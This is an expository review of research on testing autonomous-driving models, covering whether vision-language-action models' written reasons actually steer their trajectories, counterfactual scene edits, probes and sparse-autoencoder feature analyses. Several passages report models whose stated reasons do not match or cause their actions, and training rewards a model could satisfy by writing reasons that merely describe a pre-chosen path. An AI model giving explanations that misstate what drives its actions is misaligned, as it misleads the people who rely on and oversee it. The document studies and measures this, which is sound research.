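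With a suitable control, a pair of runs can disprove a safety claim. A manufacturer's claim that its model does not depend on warning signs is false if removing only the sign changes the path in even one scene, whatever kind of network the car uses. An exact SHAP score above zero could prove at most that the model responds to the sign somewhere, whereas the pair of runs shows in which scene it responds, in which direction and by how much.

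Repeating the experiment on a random sample of scenes shows roughly how common the dependence is. Suppose that removing the sign moves the path by more than half a metre in 60 of 300 randomly chosen roadworks scenes, and that control edits almost never do. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the model depends on the sign in roughly 15% to 25% of such scenes. Averaging attribution scores over the same 300 scenes would not give this figure, because a score does not predict what the car will do.

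Outsiders can run these tests too. A regulator that can feed its own scenes into the model does not have to trust the manufacturer's explanations, and can choose edits that the manufacturer did not prepare for.

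## Experiments on driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model (VLA) writes about its next manoeuvre before it plans the trajectory, so engineers can edit that text before planning begins, as well as editing the scene. Suppose a VLA at roadworks writes "moving left because the lane ahead is closed". If an engineer changes this to "staying in lane because the road is clear" and the car still moves left, the sentence did not determine the manoeuvre.

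### How text can reach the trajectory

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on four VLAs, which connect text to trajectory in three ways.

AutoVLA writes its reasons and then continues the same sequence with *action tokens*, each standing for a short movement from a fixed list. A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so the reasons are part of the input AutoVLA uses to predict each movement.

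NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, write a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". A separate diffusion planner then refines random noise into a trajectory, using what the language model computed from the images, the car's past motion and the sentence.

ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene. Its planner receives only the internal value of one special planning token, not the words themselves, so the text can affect the path only through that token. In some VLAs, the text cannot affect the path at all. Manalu and colleagues had to exclude one such model, OmniDrive, because its planner takes no input from the written reasons.

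If x stands for the images, motion data and instructions, c for the text and a for the trajectory, all four models first draw c from P(c | x) and then a from P(a | c, x). Because x is an input to both steps, a network can learn to ignore the text, in which case P(a | c, x) = P(a | x), and training may do little to prevent this. For example, if the driver in a recording stops at a red light and the training text is "stopping because the light is red", the network could learn to stop from the text, the image of the light or the car's falling speed, and all three would reproduce the recorded path. Even if the network ignored the text, the text would match the path in nearly every scene, because both follow from the same inputs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, makes the same point and calls for tests that intervene on the reasoning.

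### The developers' case

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) makes the case for driving models that reason in words. Such a model can consider alternatives before it commits to a path. People can read its reasons, other software can check them against the trajectory while the car drives, and engineers can reward good reasoning during training.

They also argue that earlier training texts were too poor to be useful. Some gave vague advice to be cautious, which fits almost any path, and others described events that happened only after the driver had acted. For their own data, annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and cite only causes that were visible before the driver acted. The resulting model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and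 had 25% fewer close encounters.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a similar benefit from text when they limited Alpamayo R1, an already trained model, to a single token of text before it planned. Its average distance from the recorded path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, and it did worse without text in clear conditions and under all eight disturbances. The increase was largest for lane changes, at 0.91 metres.

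So writing a sentence helps this model drive, but perhaps not because of what the sentence means. A network that has always written something before planning may plan worse without the text, whatever it would have said. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that reducing the number of tokens is not a clean test of reasoning, and suggest meaningless text of the same length as a better control.

### Good scores without reasons or images

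Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of the same VLA on about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives. Each version received different information. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 was given the recorded future path when it wrote the reasons for the training data, so the reasons contained useful information about the right answer. The scores below are out of 100 and cover the first three seconds of each plan.

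| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasons only | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Leaving out the reasons made no difference, and neither did leaving out both the reasons and the images. Song and colleagues propose that current training produces models that plan mainly from the car's own motion and route, with the written reasons as a by-product. They call this the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*.

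The table alone is weak support for this, because a model can pass the test without seeing the scene, so reasons that describe the scene could hardly improve the score. The result resembles the earlier finding that VAD matched recordings almost as well with its cameras blanked.

Two further experiments are more direct. In the first, the researchers took the finished model and replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. Its closed-loop score barely moved, from 92.4 to 92.2, so the trajectory cannot have followed the new decision very often. (Manalu and colleagues write that Song and colleagues did not edit the text of a fixed model, but the current version of the paper includes this test.)

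The second experiment mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a merge from the left looked like a merge from the right, and left the images unchanged. In every sample inspected, the model wrote reasons that fitted the images but planned a path that fitted the false history, so a passenger would have read a correct description of a left turn while the car went right.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favours those with the highest reward. This did not repair the link between the reasons and the path. However, the rewards covered only position, speed and the format of the answer, so the experiment does not show what rewarding a match between the path and the reasons could achieve.

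A model's written answers can also be independent of the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. The researchers put the questions to 12 vision-language models, first with normal images and then with completely black ones. On open questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with the black images.

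The questions included the camera's name and the object's position in the image, so a model could guess how a vehicle was moving without seeing the image. In the older dataset behind the test, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers. Other models did need the images. Without them, one version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60% to 23.5% on multiple-choice questions about other road users, where guessing would give about 33%.

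DriveBench tests answers rather than trajectories, and the models it tested are now old. It still shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the cameras are working. The models often wrote as if they could see the road, and some became less certain only when the question mentioned that the image was damaged.

### Editing a model's own reasons

Manalu and colleagues kept each scene fixed and changed the text in five ways:

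- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with filler, such as a row of dots of the same length.
- They swapped in a decision that the model had written for another scene.
- They had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right" with the blocked side reversed to match.
- They negated the decision with a fixed template, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path was clear and the car should proceed.

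A network can react to unfamiliar wording as well as to a change of meaning. As a control, the researchers therefore had the language model paraphrase each text without changing the decision. If D is the average distance between two trajectories, the effect of an edit in one scene is

effect = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path).

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the path further.

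The researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved, which was between 2.4 and 3.3 metres on average. The table shows the effect of each edit on a model as a percentage of the effect of blanking that model's cameras. DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset, supplied 349.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
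|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Missing or meaningless text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than a changed decision did. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Both models seem to depend on having text where the reasons normally go, but much less on what it means.

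Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning moved its path, the strongest by 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text moved it no further than a paraphrase did. A likely explanation is that the text usually repeats what the planner can already work out from the images, so deleting it changes little, but text that contradicts the images can change the path. An engineer who tried only deletion would wrongly conclude that the text has no effect.

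Alpamayo R1 falls in between. Replacing its written reasons with filler hardly changed its path, but deleting them did. Part of the benefit of writing that Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured may therefore come from having text of the expected length, as they suspected.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, but their comparison with blanking the cameras is hard to interpret because how far the path should move depends on the edit. Reversing a small nudge should move the car by a metre or so, whereas changing "stop" to "proceed" should move the end of the path by tens of metres. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than the paraphrase did. That would be about right for nudges and far too little for stops, and the average includes changes to both steering and speed. A better measure would be how often the car carried out the new decision.

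One result in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) appears to conflict with the table: replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones did not change its trajectory. However, this was tried on only one scene, and the average effect can be moderate even if many scenes show no effect.

Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the accuracy of their answers to causal questions and the error of their trajectories. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Even an exact figure would not show whether any one model's text affects its trajectory.

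*VLADriveBench* (2026) supports the broader pattern with tests that edited the models' written reasons. It found that ORION's reasons matched its actions well but did not cause them, while Alpamayo 1.5's reasons matched less well but did influence its actions. People who compare reasons with paths would therefore trust ORION's reasons more, even though they have less influence on its driving.

### Left and right

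Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text matched the planned path. For every scene in which a model wrote that it would move left or right, they looked at which side of its starting direction the path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Written and planned sides agree | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
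| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the shape of the road could explain much of this result. On a bend with a radius of R metres, a car that stays in its lane for d metres ends up about d²/(2R) metres to one side of its original direction. At 21 miles per hour, it covers about 60 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo trajectory. On a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres, it therefore ends up about 60²/600 = 6 metres to the side, which would hide a one-metre nudge in the other direction. The researchers report no correction for the road's curvature.

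*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes such a case from Alpamayo 1.5. The sentence about the trash bin came with a path that ended 6.58 metres to the right. But the lane curved right, and within it the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left. The car did nudge left, even though a check based on the path's endpoint would count the path as contradicting the sentence.

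Nudges cause another problem because *Alpamayo-R1* defines them as temporary, so the car may have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory. AutoVLA's gap of seven metres suggests that its texts more often concerned turns, which end clearly on one side. The difference between the models may therefore partly reflect the difference between turns and nudges.

Bends to the left and right should cancel out over many scenes, so a consistent nudge should leave some gap between the two groups. But a single bend can move the endpoint by several metres, so with only 155 scenes, a measured gap of 0.01 metres does not rule out a real difference of half a metre.

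Yu and colleagues offer a better estimate of how often the text and the trajectory disagree. They collected 150 sentences, each with its trajectory, from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated reconstructions of real drives. They first judged whether each sentence was reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe to follow and logical. A third were not, mostly because they described something that was not there. Of the 42 sentences about lane changes, 16 were reliable. Of the 100 reliable sentences overall, 74 matched the trajectory.

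This figure covers all manoeuvres, including following the car ahead, so it does not directly correct the 46%. But Yu and colleagues also measured how much difference the road makes by asking Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find the mismatches. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs when it received only the path relative to the car's starting direction, and four when it also received the car's position in the lane. The endpoint test has probably overstated the disagreement, but 26 mismatches in 100 cases are still far too many for a passenger to rely on the text.

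### When the cited object disappears

Manalu and colleagues then removed the object that a model gave as its reason and let the model write and plan again. They used an image editor that also erases shadows and reflections, and discarded scenes where traces of the object remained. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

The new text no longer cited the missing object in any of these cases. This is a better result than DriveBench would suggest, and it means the objects named in the text depend on the images. But the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but do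 not report how often they occur.

A VLA can pass a test of whether its reasons respond to the scene but fail a test of whether its path follows those reasons, so engineers have to run both tests.

### Why text and trajectory change together in fog

The results of Priyadershi and Frtunikj seem puzzling if the text steers the path so weakly. They found that Alpamayo R1's trajectory moved about five times as far when a disturbance changed the model's written reasons as when it left them unchanged. They describe consistent reasons as an indicator of safe planning and report a correlation of 0.99.

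The correlation across disturbances is based on only eight data points, each pairing the share of texts that changed under one disturbance with the average shift in the trajectory. Stronger noise increases both, and averaging over 1,996 scenes removes nearly all the differences between individual scenes. For single cases the correlation is 0.53, so text changes account for about 28% of the variation in the shifts.

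Neither figure measures safety. A shift is the distance from the path the model planned for the clean images, and that path may itself have been poor. The heaviest noise moved many paths a long way, but their average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. In darkness, 39% of the texts changed, but that distance rose by just 0.05 metres. The experiment was open-loop and counted no collisions. Priyadershi and colleagues nevertheless cite the 0.99 in their later work as a correlation with "trajectory safety", which overstates what the experiment measured.

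The two sets of results are compatible because the disturbance can affect both the text and the path separately. Suppose fog hides the car ahead. The image-processing part of the network fails to detect the car, so the text changes from keeping a distance to driving on a clear road. The planner uses the same damaged information and speeds up. The text and path therefore change together even if the text has no effect on the planner. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and describe the link as correlational.

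In Pearl's terms, they measured an association between text and path, while Manalu and colleagues intervened on the text. An association is enough for an alarm, which only has to go off at the right time. But such an alarm catches only faults that also affect the text, and there is no reason to expect a fault in the planner to do that.

### Training that tightens the link

Developers can reward a model for doing what it writes. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning for Alpamayo R1 included such a reward, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the agreement between reasons and actions rose by 37%. Yu and colleagues describe similar methods in other systems, including WorkDrive, which rewards agreement between a model's steering decision and its trajectory.

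The comparison between the two Alpamayo models suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model respond more to its written reasons. According to Manalu and colleagues, the models share a design, but the R1 version they tested had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo R1 reacted strongly to only one of the three changes of meaning, and Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to all three. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the agreement between left and right did not improve, though that test may be of limited value.

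Rewards can also improve the driving without improving the reasons. In a study by Foutter and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, people judged the reasons written by Alpamayo models. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. In response, Foutter and colleagues trained a separate network to assess whether reasons are faithful, and used its output as the reward.

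Tying a driving model's reasons to its actions may make it worse at causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they were built from. All four were worse at causal questions about traffic, by between 2 and 34 percentage points, and Alpamayo 1.5 declined the most. The researchers attribute the decline to rewards that tie the reasoning to familiar trajectories. That explanation is plausible, but four pairs of models are far too few to establish it.

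Rewarding agreement between a model's reasons and its planned path has a more basic limit. The model can earn the reward by learning to follow its reasons, or by learning to write reasons that describe the path it was going to plan anyway. Researchers can tell which it has learned only by editing the written reasons and checking whether the path changes.

### What a change in the text is worth to an engineer

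In the experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, the text changed in 64.7% of the cases with a large shift in the trajectory and in 10.2% of the others. As a warning sign, a change in the text therefore multiplies the odds of a large shift by 64.7 / 10.2, or about 6.3, while unchanged text multiplies them by 35.3 / 89.8, or about 0.4.

The same calculation works for the data of Yu and colleagues, who checked whether a model's written reasons matched its path and whether its trajectory would create a hazard.

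| Sign and conditions | Factor if the sign appears | Factor if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Text changes, faint noise | 19 | 0.2 |
| Text changes, all eight disturbances | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Text changes, heaviest noise | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Text and path do not match, reliable sentences only | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose that one plan in 100 has a large shift. With the factors for all eight disturbances, a change in the text raises the probability of a large shift from 1% to about 6%, and unchanged text lowers it to about 0.4%. A change is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a scene, but not to stop the car, since about 94% of such alarms would be false.

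Unchanged text is much weaker evidence of an unchanged trajectory than it appears, especially under heavy noise, when the engineer most needs that evidence. Under the heaviest noise, more than half of the trajectories whose text stayed exactly the same had shifted by more than the five-metre limit. Priyadershi and colleagues scored written reasons against their 19 criteria from safety standards, and the reasons fully met three, partly met nine and failed seven.

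Software can check for a mismatch between the text and the trajectory without a clean copy of the images, which makes a mismatch a practical warning sign, but the software needs a detailed map of the lanes. With that map, the check by Claude Opus 5.5 flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. In the other two unsafe cases, the car did what the text described, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them. The factors for this method are also rough because there were only nine unsafe cases.

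A VLA that moves left at the roadworks because of the warning sign can write that the lane is closed. That sentence will be true, match the path and stay the same from one moment to the next, so it would not expose the shortcut. The engineer would discover the problem only by removing the sign, or by finding what the text and the trajectory both depend on inside the network.

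## Experiments on the features inside driving models

A driving model computes a long series of intermediate results between its input and its trajectory. Each is a list of numbers called an *activity vector*. Engineers can record these vectors over thousands of scenes, look for patterns in them, and change them to see whether the trajectory changes. If a pattern in the VLA at the roadworks varied with the warning sign and affected both the sentence and the path, it would reveal a cause that neither output shows.

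### Reading a quantity that somebody has named

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, which predicts a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where nearby cars would be one to four seconds later. They used models that had learned to drive by imitation or by trial and error in a simulator, and examined simulated collisions. In the imitation model, the probe's signal for the area around the car rose clearly only in the last second before impact, too late to avoid it. The crash alone would not have shown whether the model had failed to predict the other car's movement or had predicted it and kept driving.

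A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. Probes could read whether an object was present in every model tested, but often could not read which way it was facing. Sometimes a probe could read the right answer from a model's activity, but the model still answered wrongly. In the driving VLA studied in *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), a probe could read the navigation command almost perfectly after the first layer, but the trajectory formed much deeper in the network.

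To test whether the models used their representation of a nearby car, Jeon and colleagues changed the activity that represented it, so that the car's predicted position moved. The model's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for a third model. But they read the plan with another probe and did not have the models drive the new path. When they removed all other cars from the simulation, the models left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. This was their clearest sign of a shortcut, and the test needed no probe.

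Some uses of probes don't require an explanation. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses probes to predict which unfinished candidate trajectory will turn out best, so that the planner completes only that one. The drawback of using probes to find shortcuts is that somebody must first choose which quantity to probe for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

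A sparse autoencoder builds its own list of quantities. Engineers train one as follows:

1. They pick a place in the finished driving model and record the activity vector x there for many scenes.
2. They set up a *dictionary* of m features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x. There are usually more features than numbers in x.
3. A small network, the encoder, gives each feature a strength zᵢ for the scene. A sparsity rule keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
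4. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector from the features that remain: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.
5. A computer adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over all recorded vectors.

The dictionary is usually large because networks seem to store more features than they have numbers, so each number helps represent several unrelated features. The sparsity rule pushes the autoencoder to describe each scene with a few features that apply to it.

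Suppose a vector has two numbers, (3.1, 2.2), and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The autoencoder might rebuild the vector as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2) and leave the third feature at zero. The loss for this scene is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

To name a feature, an engineer sorts the recorded scenes by the feature's strength and looks at those at the top. If they all show roadworks, "roadworks" is a reasonable first guess. To test its effect, the engineer sets its strength to zero, rebuilds the vector and runs the rest of the driving model on the result. In the example, switching off the first feature changes (3, 2) to (0, 2). If the car no longer moves left, the feature contributed to that movement.

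Naming a feature from its top scenes is especially unreliable when the model has learned a shortcut. If every recorded roadworks has both a sign and a barrier, the top scenes for a sign feature and a barrier feature look the same. The person naming the feature can then miss the shortcut because of the same correlation that let the model learn it. Determining which cue the feature responds to requires scenes with only a sign or only a barrier.

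### A dictionary for a planner that scores its options

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this method to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS rates a large set of candidate trajectories. It has a separate output, or *scoring head*, for each criterion, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, and it picks the candidate with the best combined rating. iPad refines a set of proposed trajectories and gives each an overall rating.

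They inserted the autoencoder directly before the scoring stage, where the model holds one vector per candidate trajectory. Information from the cameras and the car's own motion can affect a trajectory's score only through its vector. Besides the reconstruction loss, they trained the autoencoder with a term that revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

They then compared dictionaries of different sizes on GTRS. For the "clarity" column below, they found the single feature that correlates best with each of the car's speed, acceleration and route command, then averaged those correlations. The driving score is the overall score, out of 1, from NAVSIM, the test on real recordings.

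| Features in dictionary | Active at once | Variance rebuilt | Clarity | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |

Small dictionaries lose detail and force several meanings into one feature. Large ones gave better driving scores but spread the same information over more features, so no single feature clearly represented speed. Motzkus and Bernhard also suspected that a large dictionary would memorise particular drives, because NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drive. They chose the dictionary with 256 features, which is far smaller relative to the vector than is usual for language models.

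The last column deserves more discussion than it receives in the paper. Going from 64 to 128 features improved the reconstruction, but the driving score fell by 0.067. With one of the largest dictionaries, the model drove better than the original, although nobody had corrected anything and a reconstruction cannot add information about the road. Swapping one good autoencoder for another can therefore change the score by more than a tenth, so a gain of that size after a repair may not come from the repair.

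### From features to scoring heads

To name features, Motzkus and Bernhard grouped those that respond to the same scenes and looked at the scenes that activated each group most strongly. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and another to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Motzkus and Bernhard also drew heat maps for single features, but heat maps can mislead here too about conditions such as lighting.

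A feature can be highly active and still count against the trajectory the model selects. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns did this when the selected trajectory went straight on.

The next step was to link features to scoring heads, in what researchers call a *circuit*. Testing every feature on every head is slow, so they first made an estimate: how fast the head's rating changes with the feature, multiplied by how far the feature is from its average. They then tested the most promising features directly. If f is the rating a head gives, the influence of feature i is

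influence = average over scenes of |f(all features as they are) − f(feature i set to its average)|.

Finally, they dropped links that were weak compared with the strongest link to the same head.

The "car ahead" features influenced every head. Much of this makes sense, since a car in front limits progress and makes collisions possible. When the researchers repeated the analysis for candidates that would probably hit the car ahead, the features' influence on the collision heads grew, as it should.

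But one of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light rating. A car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the model seems to have learned to judge compliance with the light partly from the traffic. Nobody had suspected this shortcut beforehand. It could fail at a red light with no queue, or behind a driver who runs the light.

The circuit does not show that either failure happens. It is based on only the ten scenes that activated each feature most strongly, and a feature that influences a candidate path's rating changes the chosen path only if it changes which candidate ranks first. To test for these failures, an engineer would need to compare red-light scenes with and without a car ahead. NAVSIM's scores are little help because GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

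The rating is also hard to explain with methods that look for what activates a network, because it is highest when there is no sign of a violation, including when there is no traffic light at all. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models score violations instead.

They also removed iPad's inputs one at a time and found, unexpectedly, that losing the rear camera left the feature activity unchanged. Small changes in the rear image had no measurable effect on the output either. A car that ignores what is behind it may do well on these recordings and still be dangerous when it changes lanes in front of faster traffic. This was the same kind of test as blanking VAD's cameras, and an engineer could have found the problem without an autoencoder by comparing trajectories.

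### Switching three features off

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it by setting three features (177, 59 and 71) to zero in every scene. The overall driving score was 0.524 for the original model, 0.496 with the autoencoder inserted and 0.593 with the three features zeroed.

| NAVSIM score | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
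| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

This is a real improvement on the benchmark, scored by NAVSIM's own rules rather than by the model's ratings of itself. It is less clear that the researchers repaired a flaw they understood. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they correlated with it. They do not say what any of the three represents. They also left on feature 58, which had the suspicious link to traffic lights.

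The pattern of scores also has a simpler explanation, which is that the car makes about 16% less progress and so has fewer chances in a few seconds to hit something or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard themselves describe the new behaviour as more conservative. They don't report the effect of switching off three random features, or of simply giving progress less weight in the final choice. Either control would show how much of the gain depends on these particular features. The gain over the original model is 0.069, but the larger dictionary had already gained 0.028 by accident.

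They also do not report choosing the features on one set of drives and testing them on another. NAVSIM scores each plan once, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The paper's introduction calls NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark, so the paper goes too far when it later describes the result as improved closed-loop behaviour.

### Checking features with edited images

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of naming features more directly, by editing the scene. They built a small planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. It proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and selects one. Their main autoencoder works on the 384-number vector that the planner uses to make its proposals. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which 24 can be active at once.

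Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The groups recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, but that instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the features had mainly preserved information the network already had.

The researchers therefore checked how much the features depend on the camera. They ran each of 9,000 images with all six combinations of three route instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the instruction and the motion history alone.

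To find features that respond to particular objects, researchers used an image editor to turn green lights red (193 images), add stop signs (46) and add pedestrians (145), among other changes. They kept the motion history and the instruction fixed. In one example, turning the lights red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping.

They then raised individual features by hand and measured the change in braking. Some features gave good control over braking. Raising feature 137, for example, increased it in all 64 scenes tested. But among the features that responded most to the edits, a feature's response only weakly predicted its effect on braking. If an edit that should stop the car raised a feature, raising that feature by hand should also increase braking. The direction of the response matched the direction of the effect in 61% of cases, compared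 with about half by chance, and the correlation was 0.17. Many features that react to a red light evidently do little to stop the car by themselves.

Correlations in ordinary driving can mislead even more. Features that correlated with sharper planned curves in the recordings tended to make the path straighter when the researchers increased them. An engineer who named such a feature from the scenes where it was most active, then switched it off to make curves gentler, might make them sharper instead.

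The edits also have problems. In one failed case, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. The permitted edits did not include a control, such as a blank sign.

Gagvani and colleagues trained a small additional network to correct the planner's ratings, using the features as input. This reduced trajectory selection error by 3.44%, the study's headline result. They did not switch off any features or remove a known flaw. The planner's average error was 1.40 metres, so the improvement is about five centimetres. The same correction network reduced the error by 2.74% when it received the original activity vector, and by 2.86% with an encoder trained from scratch for the task, so the autoencoder itself contributed about one centimetre. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was entirely open-loop.

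### Editing the activity before a crash

A more demanding test is whether changing a model's internal activity can prevent a specific crash. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, using models that both predict the scene and plan a path. Their dictionaries use blocks of up to four directions, because one direction may be too simple to represent an object such as a car.

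They took 16 cases in which a planned path led to an at-fault collision in simulation and searched for an edit to one or two blocks that would prevent it. In the run used to choose the edits, 15 of the 16 cases avoided the collision. With two further sets of random numbers, 11 avoided it every time, and only six of those also passed all the checks on comfort, road boundaries and other aspects of driving every time.

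In one case, the car was about to hit a box truck. The researchers strengthened a direction within a block that responds to the rear ends of cars, and the car slowed down in time. Three random directions within the same block did not prevent the crash, a kind of control that the GTRS repair lacked. But the researchers had fitted the successful direction to make the car slow down in another scene. The change was about ten times as large as the original activity in that layer, and it also worked when they applied it only outside the part of the image containing the truck. It therefore looks more like a way to trigger braking than a correction of how the model perceived the truck.

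In another case, removing a block associated with roads led the car to avoid a delivery truck, but so did removing one of three random alternatives. Tao and colleagues call the interventions preliminary. They chose the edits using the same scenes on which they report success. The car also followed one four-second plan without replanning, and other vehicles did not react.

### Who decides that a feature is a flaw

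These experiments can all show that a feature affects the output. Calling that influence a flaw requires a standard for which features should affect the output, and neither the autoencoder nor the driving data contains one. Motzkus and Bernhard used common sense to judge that a car ahead is not a proper reason for a traffic-light rating, and *Causal Agents* relied on human labels.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose physics as the judge, since recordings alone cannot separate a shortcut that always holds from a true cause. Their method removes one detected object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the path moves. It also estimates how plausible it is that the object could affect the car, from the object's type, whether it is in the car's way and how soon the two could collide. In simplified form,

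suspicion = influence on the path × (1 − physical plausibility).

The test used a simple artificial planner with planted shortcuts that made it brake for roadside mailboxes and billboards. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the planted dependences, but only 34% of the flags were correct, because real hazards also influence the planner. Adding the physical rule raised the share of correct flags to 95%, and the method still found 89% of the dependences.

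The rule is well suited to the planted shortcuts because they involve objects beside the road, which it treats as irrelevant. It would miss the traffic-light shortcut in GTRS because it counts a car directly ahead as physically relevant, whatever the model uses that car for. A rule based on collisions would also treat the traffic light itself as irrelevant, since traffic lights don't collide with anything. Deciding what a driver should respond to requires traffic law and judgement as well as physics.

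Guo and colleagues also show that a repair method can easily pass a test without fixing anything. Suppose the method hides every object the rule classifies as irrelevant, and the test then deletes those same objects to see whether the path changes. Nothing is left to delete, so the method always gets a perfect score. They avoid this by inserting a new irrelevant object after the repair. Ordinary open-loop error can't replace this test, because the standard measures changed by less than 0.1 metres when they suppressed suspicious objects in a real planner, SparseDrive.

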